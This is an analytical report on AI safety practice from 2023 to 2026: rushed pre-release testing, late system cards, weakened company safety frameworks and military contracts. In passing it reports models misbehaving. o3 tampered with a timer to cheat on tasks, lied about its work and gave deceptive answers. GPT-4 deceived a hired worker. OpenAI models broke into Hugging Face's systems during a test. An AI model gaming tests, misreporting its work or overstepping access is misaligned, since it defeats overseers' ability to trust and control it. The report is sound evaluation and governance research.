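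In one to three weeks, testers can find obvious weaknesses by running existing tests and trying well-known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They usually can't design a test for an ability they have just noticed, build the software a model needs to attempt a long task, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A low score after a week may therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers never got it working properly. Charnock and colleagues call the second case a false negative, a dangerous ability that exists but goes undetected. Lack of time can also lead testers to overestimate a danger, because they can't rerun a test that gave a surprising result.

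Short tests are particularly likely to miss rare behaviour. METR caught o3 cheating on about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the timer meant to measure its program's speed. If each attempt carried an independent 1 percent chance of cheating, a tester who ran 100 attempts would see none 37 percent of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance of missing it would fall to 5 percent. A tester with little time and a usage limit may not be able to run 300 attempts at long tasks.

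Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 is the clearest example of a test that ran out of time. Apollo received a first version of the model on 24 January and a second two days later. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February and disclosed this in its system card.

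Testers need the right kind of access as well as enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can only type questions and read answers may miss dangers that fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internal workings would reveal. Long access also has a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model and leave the testers with a report on a version that nobody will use. Some testers now doubt that the weeks before release are the right time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued in 2026 that a badly behaved model could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. He could point to a case from that month, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

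### Late and missing system cards

When a company publishes no system card, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the tests or kept the results to itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. Until then, the public used the model without a full account of the hurried tests that the Washington Post described in July. Outside red teamers kept working until late June, partly because GPT-4o's voice feature had not come out yet.

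Three more cases followed in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, labelled it experimental, and did not publish a model card until mid-April, so the model spent most of its 16 days at the top of Epoch's index without one. The experimental label made little practical difference because people could already use the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Its index score supports that description, but o3-mini and GPT-4.5 also scored below OpenAI's previous best, and OpenAI published safety reports for both. The company seems to have decided case by case. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in late August, after customers had been using the model for about six weeks.

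These lapses support the 2023 predictions, and they are broader evidence than the testing periods because they involve three companies. They were not the rule, however, as OpenAI published its system cards for o3 and GPT-5 with the models. Grok 4 is the worst case, because xAI sold it as a leading model and offered no excuse comparable to Google's, which was that its release was experimental.

### How a system card changed in two years

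Companies tested for more things in 2025 than in 2023, which is the main argument against the view that safety testing declined. The system cards for GPT-4 and o3 are a good pair to compare because both come from OpenAI and each describes a major advance. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* also covers o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day as o3.

| Item | GPT-4, March 2023 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 |
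|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Twelve broad areas, from weapons and privacy to economic effects | Three areas with formal danger thresholds (biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement), plus tests of everyday harms |
| Outside testers | More than 50 individual experts, and ARC | METR, Apollo, the security firm Pattern Labs, the US and UK safety institutes, and red teamers for images |
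| Version that outsiders tested | ARC had earlier versions only | Early checkpoints and near-final candidates, though METR's work used earlier checkpoints |
| Biology | Experts questioned the model by hand | Four question sets, including 350 virology problems, with scores from human experts for comparison on some of them |
| Hacking | Experts tried tasks such as writing phishing emails and finding flaws in code | More than 100 break-in exercises, a simulated company network, and Pattern Labs' own tests |
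| Acting without human help | ARC's preliminary trials found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself | METR estimated that o3 completes tasks that take a person about 90 minutes half the time |
| Deception | One much-quoted incident, in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight | Apollo's dedicated tests, in which o3 sometimes broke promises and lied about what it had done |
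| Effect on competitors | A section on acceleration risk, with forecasts | No such section |

The later card is much more rigorous. In 2023 OpenAI had automated scores for subjects such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, but relied on experts' impressions for the most serious dangers. In 2025 it compared o3's answers about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure with those of 19 PhD scientists. It also tested versions of o3 with the training to refuse harmful requests removed, which gives a better idea of what the model can do. That partly answers Criddle's sources, although removing refusals is a smaller step than teaching a model virology.

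The early card includes forecasts of acceleration risk, which makes it broader in that respect. OpenAI published no such forecasts for o3 two years later, when competition was far more intense.

OpenAI tested its next major model more broadly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds tests for flattery, for hidden instructions planted in web pages, and for models that misreport their own work. On programming tasks that an obstacle made impossible, o3 gave a deceptive answer 47 percent of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model did so 17 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside evaluations of GPT-5 in areas including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. Biology experts also tried their own scenarios on a version that refused nothing.

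METR's record shows the same growth. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one report produced in partnership with AI developers in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. METR's access was lowest between the 2023 and 2024 reports. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 essay, said METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. One of the 2024 reports and four of the 2025 reports came out on the day the model was released.

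More tests do not necessarily mean more safety, because the models became more dangerous over the same period. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. One of its main biology tests was also close to the point where every new model does well, so that it can no longer show which model is more dangerous. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* quotes METR's warning that testing abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

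On this evidence, OpenAI's testing became broader and more precise between 2023 and 2025, but testers often had less time. The published system cards don't show what testers would have found with more time, so it is unclear whether the margin of safety shrank.

### What companies would have to disclose

A page of dates in every system card would make it much easier to tell whether testing was cut short. It would show when managers set the launch date, when each group of testers received each version, and when the people responsible for approving the release saw the results. It would also list any tests that staff planned but dropped, and any requests for more time. Companies would have to publish the page for minor updates as well as major models, so that readers could compare similar releases. Outside testers would need the right to publish their own dates without the company's approval.

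For GPT-4o, the most useful record would be the log of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results. The testing team warned the board in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results. The log would show whether the board finished its analysis before 13 May 2024, and what result would have made OpenAI switch to the older version. For o3, OpenAI would need to name the tests assigned to the testers who had less than a week, and state which tests they completed.

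## Whether published safety frameworks were weakened

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies loosened far more of their written safety commitments than they tightened, which fits the warning that competition would weaken safety standards. But no company had published such commitments before September 2023, and at least two companies strengthened their safeguards when their models approached a dangerous level. Which commitments changed, and why, therefore matters more than how many changed.

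### How a framework works

A safety framework links a capability threshold to a test and a required safeguard. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. OpenAI tests for this with automated question sets covering five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

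If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen or could carry out the whole process without human help. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

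A company can weaken its safety framework without changing most of the text. Raising the threshold, making the test easier or accepting a weaker safeguard would each let a more dangerous model pass, and changing a single "will" to "may" might do the same.

### Counting the changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study completed in September 2026, provides the fullest count. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 companies' frameworks, and seven of the companies had published more than one version. The study traces 710 commitments across 12 revisions, counting a commitment again each time it appears in a new comparison. It defines a commitment as any statement that ties the company to a practice, however loosely.

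Zhu looked for each older commitment's counterpart in the newer version and coded the commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Commitments with no predecessor counted as additions. Rewording counted as a change only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would publish, or what a test result would require. Zhu treated "will" as more binding than "aim to", and "aim to" as more binding than "may".

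Companies completed six of the 12 revisions by the end of 2025. In the table, "loosened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share | Share if additions count as strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 to October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| xAI, draft of 10 February to draft of 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
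| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11% |
| All six | 113 | 32 | 52 | 78% | 57% |

When companies meaningfully changed an existing commitment, they loosened it 78 percent of the time. Of all 274 commitments in the older versions, they loosened 41 percent and left 129 (47 percent) unchanged.

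Even when new commitments are counted alongside strengthened ones, loosened commitments make up 57 percent of the changes (113, against 84 strengthened or new). The weakening share excludes new commitments.

Neither figure is weighted by the importance of the commitments. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with a promise to reduce risk promptly. Each change counted as one loosened commitment.

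The coding has other weaknesses. Zhu coded a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share for all 12 revisions from 75 to 70 percent. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had also written the rules, settled the disputed cases. Other Claude models then checked the codes, but no second person did. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of these models coded 78 and 77 percent as weakened, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's codes, so the published figures may be several points too high. Claude also coded its own maker's policy, although leaving Anthropic out of the six revisions lowers the share only to 75 percent.

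The study was mainly about whether companies tell readers what they have changed. In the eight revisions that came with some explanation, companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the changes and gave no hint of 30 percent. They clearly identified 48 percent of the commitments they strengthened but only 30 percent of those they loosened, so anyone who relied on their summaries would have formed too favourable a picture. Zhu does not conclude that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of what is new.

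### Clauses about rivals

Most of the loosened commitments have no visible connection to competition, but one in OpenAI's April 2025 revision does. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

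Critics saw the clause as proof that a race to the bottom had begun. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed the company's decisions. Tegmark said the race was speeding up. The clause does show that OpenAI expected rivals to put its safeguards under pressure and wanted room to respond. But adding the clause did not itself lower OpenAI's standards, and the company's own rules require it to disclose any use of the clause. OpenAI also listed the clause in its changelog, which left out many of its other changes.

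In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that three of OpenAI's competitors also had wording that tied their standards to those of others. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision introduced a provision that let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed. Meta's top threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

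These clauses have a reasonable purpose. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that refuses to give the same help protects few people and loses customers. But the clauses also make every company's standard depend on the least careful company. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than its rival limits this problem, because two companies that both followed the rule could not use it to drop below each other's standards. A developer with no framework can still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised to.

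Competition may also have affected the framework by speeding up releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI could now improve its models more often and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. It attributed the faster pace to advances in reasoning models and did not mention rivals. Whatever the cause, OpenAI changed its testing to fit its release schedule, when a more cautious company might have slowed its releases instead.

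### Changes close to a launch

xAI's revision of August 2025 raises the most serious doubts. The February draft had committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the new text, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, which became "may notify". Stelling and colleagues add that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Within weeks of selling a model that crossed its proposed limits, xAI adopted a policy without them.

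xAI had labelled the earlier text a draft, so it could say it had never adopted those limits. Its next revision, in December, strengthened three commitments, added five and loosened one. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions, so they don't show whether it was reacting to competitors.

Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The standard belonged to a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to build weapons of mass destruction. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In its list of past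 versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions, than through one of the few employees able to steal the model. This argument is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible in October 2024, when Anthropic revised the standard and had no launch that depended on meeting it. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic could not easily have met the older wording by the launch date. Zhu did not trace this revision, so it is not among the 113.

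Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research became vaguer rather than openly weaker. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. When the company announced the September version, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. In that version, a model reaches the threshold only if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates". Without a number, it is harder for anyone outside the company to say that a model has crossed the line. The removal of "could be used" may matter more, since a model that could double the pace of research would no longer meet the definition until someone had used it that way.

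Meta changed its framework without changing the version number. The file it posted in late March 2025, about a week before it released Llama 4, applied only to models that exceeded the frontier and no longer to those that matched it. Zhu found this by comparing copies of the file and left it out of the main count.

### Promises that took effect

The first frameworks had no predecessors, so each one added written commitments. A company that later loosened a strict policy could still be promising more than it had before publishing one. The weakening share does not reflect this initial gain because it counts only changes to existing frameworks.

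Some of the promises also changed what companies did. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for the safeguards it would need once its models became more dangerous. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, would screen users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and could block an answer while Claude was still writing it. Slower systems would look for misuse that the classifiers had missed, and staff would fix new jailbreaks as they appeared. The plans also covered security, including a rule that no single employee could access the model's weights without approval.

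Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a later company announcement. It did so with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had first narrowed the security standard within these stricter protections, so the narrower version took effect in the same month as the rest.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer for its user, as having High biological capability and switched on the safeguards its framework required. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold.

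These cases are the clearest evidence that the frameworks were not only for show. Each company had written down what it would do if a model reached a certain level of danger, and did all or most of it while close rivals were releasing their own models. But both companies still released their products. Adding a filter to a model costs much less than withholding it, so neither case shows whether a company would have kept a promise to stop.

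### Were the early promises badly calibrated?

The companies' best defence is that they wrote their first frameworks with little experience and then corrected their mistakes. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the looser wording may reflect what the companies learned. They point out that outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat unless the company explains the change.

Anthropic's 2024 revision contains believable corrections. Its first policy required full dangerous-capability testing every three months. The company found that this schedule forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, so it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. Another rule had required a safety margin large enough that a model would stay below the threshold even if the computing effort behind it grew sixfold. Anthropic acknowledged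 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. It replaced the rule with a general requirement to make informal estimates.

The second example also shows that the defence is limited, because a company that cannot measure its safety margin can either give up the margin or slow down until it can measure it. The science alone is no reason to prefer the first option. The 2023 warnings were about which option a company would choose when rivals were close.

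In the six revisions, companies loosened 113 promises and strengthened 32. If the original promises had simply been inaccurate, one might expect a more even split. The imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, but it could have an innocent cause. Cautious people writing a first policy may deliberately make it too strict, in which case most honest corrections would loosen it. Zhu does not assume that the changes should balance, because no theory predicts that they would.

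The changes at Google DeepMind and xAI don't look like recalibration, though both companies may have had good reasons for them. A company that finds a number wrong would normally replace it with a better one, but Google DeepMind removed its number and xAI dropped the capability thresholds in its draft. xAI's later policies did set other numerical limits. Zhu quotes one from December 2025, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, but it applies to how a model behaves rather than what it can do.

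OpenAI's rule on testing fine-tuned models is another doubtful case. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had only partly kept its promise to test specially trained versions of its models. The framework OpenAI published that month generally required such tests only for models it planned to let people download. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was happy to see the framework updated. OpenAI had a case for the narrower rule, since outsiders can retrain a downloaded model much more freely than one on OpenAI's servers. But it had not fully followed the old rule, and its changelog did not say that the broader requirement had been removed.

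OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as a danger under the framework is easier to defend. OpenAI said that mass manipulation did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would address manipulation through its usage rules instead. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a wider pattern of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them. According to METR, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework does cover harmful manipulation, so companies were not all dropping the same commitments.

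Taken together, the explanations cover a fair number of Anthropic's changes and some of OpenAI's. They do little for xAI, which gave none.

### How much the frameworks promised

A revision cannot weaken a safety framework much if the framework commits the company to very little. Stelling and colleagues measured how much all 12 frameworks promised by comparing them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, covering how the company finds, measures, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks.

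Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Google DeepMind with 20, xAI with 16 and the Canadian developer Cohere with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new.

Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. The frameworks called risks "severe" or "acceptable" without defining the words in a way an outsider could check. None committed to a real process for finding risks not already listed. OpenAI's first framework had committed to one, with a group of staff assigned to look for new kinds of risk, but the April 2025 version dropped the commitment. Most companies also left the final decision to executives and had no risk officer or internal auditor who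 could challenge it.

The standard is severe, since aviation and nuclear power developed their rules over decades, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues are affiliated with SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. Most of the scores describe one moment, so they can't show a trend.

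Vague promises help explain why it is hard to catch a company breaking its word. If a framework says that the company will act "as appropriate", no later decision clearly violates it. The public may lose little when a vague promise is removed, but a company with vague promises also has less need to revise them when a rival gets ahead. The weakening share can therefore make a company that began with firm commitments look worse than one that never made any. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores and, excluding xAI's February edit, which changed only about a word, the highest weakening shares.

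### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the firmest promise of all in its first framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

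Anthropic's commitment to pause became narrower in October 2024. The first version of its policy had referred to a pause, but the second said that Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not provide the required safeguards at once. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog. The second version still committed the company to pausing training in some circumstances, for example if a model in training was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready.

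Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) removed the unilateral commitment. The company blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

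Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pause commitment is very close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023, and Anthropic was the company with the most reason to prove them wrong. But the decision came in 2026, after the period covered here. Anthropic kept a version of the commitment from 2023 to 2025, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and others go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the commitment because it expected rivals to force it to break the promise, though they had not yet done so.

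It is unclear how firm the commitment ever was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On that reading, Anthropic used an existing exception. But many people had understood the commitment as unconditional, and Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get that impression.

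The revision also committed Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, having outside experts review some of those reports, and maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. Zhu counts 26 additions, 4 strengthened commitments and 56 loosened ones.

The policy replaces the unilateral pause with promises that depend on rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. This is how a player behaves when the two-company game is a stag hunt, but the player has to know what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell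 whether either condition applies.

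## Military contracts with AI companies

AI companies also loosened their limits on military work. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's published rules banned military use of its models, and Google had promised since 2018 not to use AI for weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each had contracts with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. These contracts are only a first step toward the outcome the 2023 texts warned of, in which commanders hand decisions about force to machines.

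### From bans to contracts

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing the change, keeping the ban on using its models to develop or use weapons but dropping the ban on military work in general. A spokesperson told Verdict that the old wording had left it unclear whether OpenAI could help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure widely used software. That is a good reason to allow cyber defence, but OpenAI could have done so with a narrow exception. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody counted the work as weapons development.

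Anthropic wrote narrow exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons. In November 2024 it began supplying Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through the software contractor Palantir, on Amazon servers accredited for classified work. Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* lists the intended uses as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions. The companies promised that officials would keep the authority to make decisions. Palantir's technology chief spoke of giving the government and its allies an "asymmetric AI advantage", but nobody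 named a rival country.

Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors the same month. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, gave competition with China as a reason. He wrote that China and other competitors were "racing to develop their own open source models" and that American models should become the world standard instead. He announced no ban on particular military uses, though he said that governments should use AI ethically and within international law. Meta would have had trouble enforcing a stricter rule, because a contractor can run Llama on its own servers.

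OpenAI moved closer to weapons work in December 2024, when it partnered with Anduril, which makes drones and air defences. They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks, to help US and allied forces "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats" in real time. In their announcement, reprinted in ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies promised "robust oversight" and cited an "accelerating race between the United States and China". Suchman had been right that OpenAI's new wording left room for such work. The January policy still banned the use of weapons, but OpenAI was now helping to improve a system for shooting down aircraft.

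On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to pursue certain uses of AI. The deleted passage had listed weapons among the "AI applications we will not pursue", according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also dropped a promise about surveillance. When reporters asked why, Google pointed them to a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that mentioned neither promise. The post referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. In it, Google said it would respect international law and check whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks". Outsiders would find this harder to check than a ban on weapons, because only Google can say how it weighed a project's benefits against its risks.

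In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of military missions. The office's head said AI would help the armed forces "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". Anthropic similarly said it was taking part because democracies must keep their technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse".

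xAI won its award in the month of the "MechaHitler" episode, before it had published a model card for Grok 4. Whatever the Pentagon was looking for in a supplier, a clean safety record was not essential.

In these announcements, the companies between them cited China, authoritarian states and global competition, but none cited another American AI company as a reason for dropping a limit. Google dropped its pledge a little over a year after OpenAI changed its policy, so Google may have been following a competitor, but the timing could be the same if both companies were responding to a rich customer that had started buying.

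### What the military bought

The 2023 warnings were about machines killing without a human decision, automatic retaliation, and accidents that escalate faster than people can stop them. Most of the publicly disclosed contract work is far from any of these.

| Kind of work | Published examples | What a mistake could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | OpenAI's pilot project on service members' health care and purchasing data; Oracle's use of Llama on aircraft maintenance documents | Delays, wasted money or a faulty repair |
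| Cyber defence | OpenAI's work with DARPA and part of its pilot project | A missed break-in |
| Intelligence analysis | Claude on classified networks, through Palantir | A false warning, or an attack on the wrong target |
| Planning | A version of Llama, adapted by the company Scale AI, for planning operations and finding an enemy's vulnerabilities | A bad plan that a hurried commander approves |
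| Weapons | OpenAI's and Anduril's work on drone defence | A shot at a harmless aircraft |

Drone defence comes closest to the first warning. A drone can arrive before an operator has time to study it, so the defender has a strong reason to let software decide. Anduril and OpenAI said their models would "reduce the burden on human operators", but did not say whether a person would approve each shot. Still, letting software shoot down an unmanned aircraft is a much smaller step than letting it choose a human target, and since the 1980s warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

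None of the published agreements covers automatic retaliation, but accidental escalation could begin with ordinary intelligence analysis. A model might mistake an exercise for preparations to attack and recommend a quick response. A promise that people will keep their authority to decide may not prevent escalation, because officials could approve every step without having time to check the model's original mistake.

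The public knows little about how the armed forces use these models, because most of the information comes from the buyer and the sellers, who don't always describe a contract the same way. OpenAI (2025) described its award as help with "administrative operations" and cyber defence, subject to its usage policies. The Pentagon described the same contract in terms of "warfighting and enterprise domains", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). Both descriptions could be accurate, since the contract was for prototypes and left room for many uses. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon paid $2 million at the start, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how much work OpenAI did.

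CDAO wrote in the July 2025 announcement that it was supplying generative AI models through several military platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to find and track potential targets. The office did not say which models it had added to Maven or what they did there.

The companies' published policies also don't show whether a chatbot company's model has ever chosen a human target. Anthropic states in its usage policy that it may adjust the restrictions in contracts with certain governments, so a military customer may not be bound by the public rules. The Intercept had to sue for the records on all four companies that Biddle (2026) used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that it has never happened, especially in classified work.

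### Limits that governments agreed on

By the end of 2024, dozens of countries had agreed to some limits on military AI by endorsing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. They promised, among other things, to test military AI rigorously, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Meta's Nick Clegg cited the declaration when the company opened Llama to the military.

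The declaration is not legally binding, and China did not endorse it. A promise made by allies does not reassure a commander who fears that the enemy will automate. The declaration may still have improved how its signatories test and supervise their own systems, which would reduce accidents whatever China did.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement bears directly on automatic retaliation and shows that the two main rivals could accept the same limit. But it was an easy promise to make, since neither government had announced a plan to give up that control. The agreement included no inspections and did not cover conventional weapons. It also did not cover AI that warns of an attack, which could mislead the people making the decision.

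### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused on 26 February. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

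Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A rule that allows all lawful uses would not prevent this. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually become critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

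Anthropic seems to have loosened its restrictions before the dispute. When it first made exceptions for government agencies, it kept a general ban on designing or using weapons. In 2026 Amodei named only the two exclusions, described partly autonomous weapons as vital to the defence of democracy, and listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear when Anthropic relaxed the older ban or how far.

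After Anthropic's refusal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. The company had a reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, but even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its 2025 contract.

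The courts have disagreed about whether the government may label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one of Hegseth's two designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal. While the ruling stands, any company that insists on a safety limit could be labelled a security risk for it.

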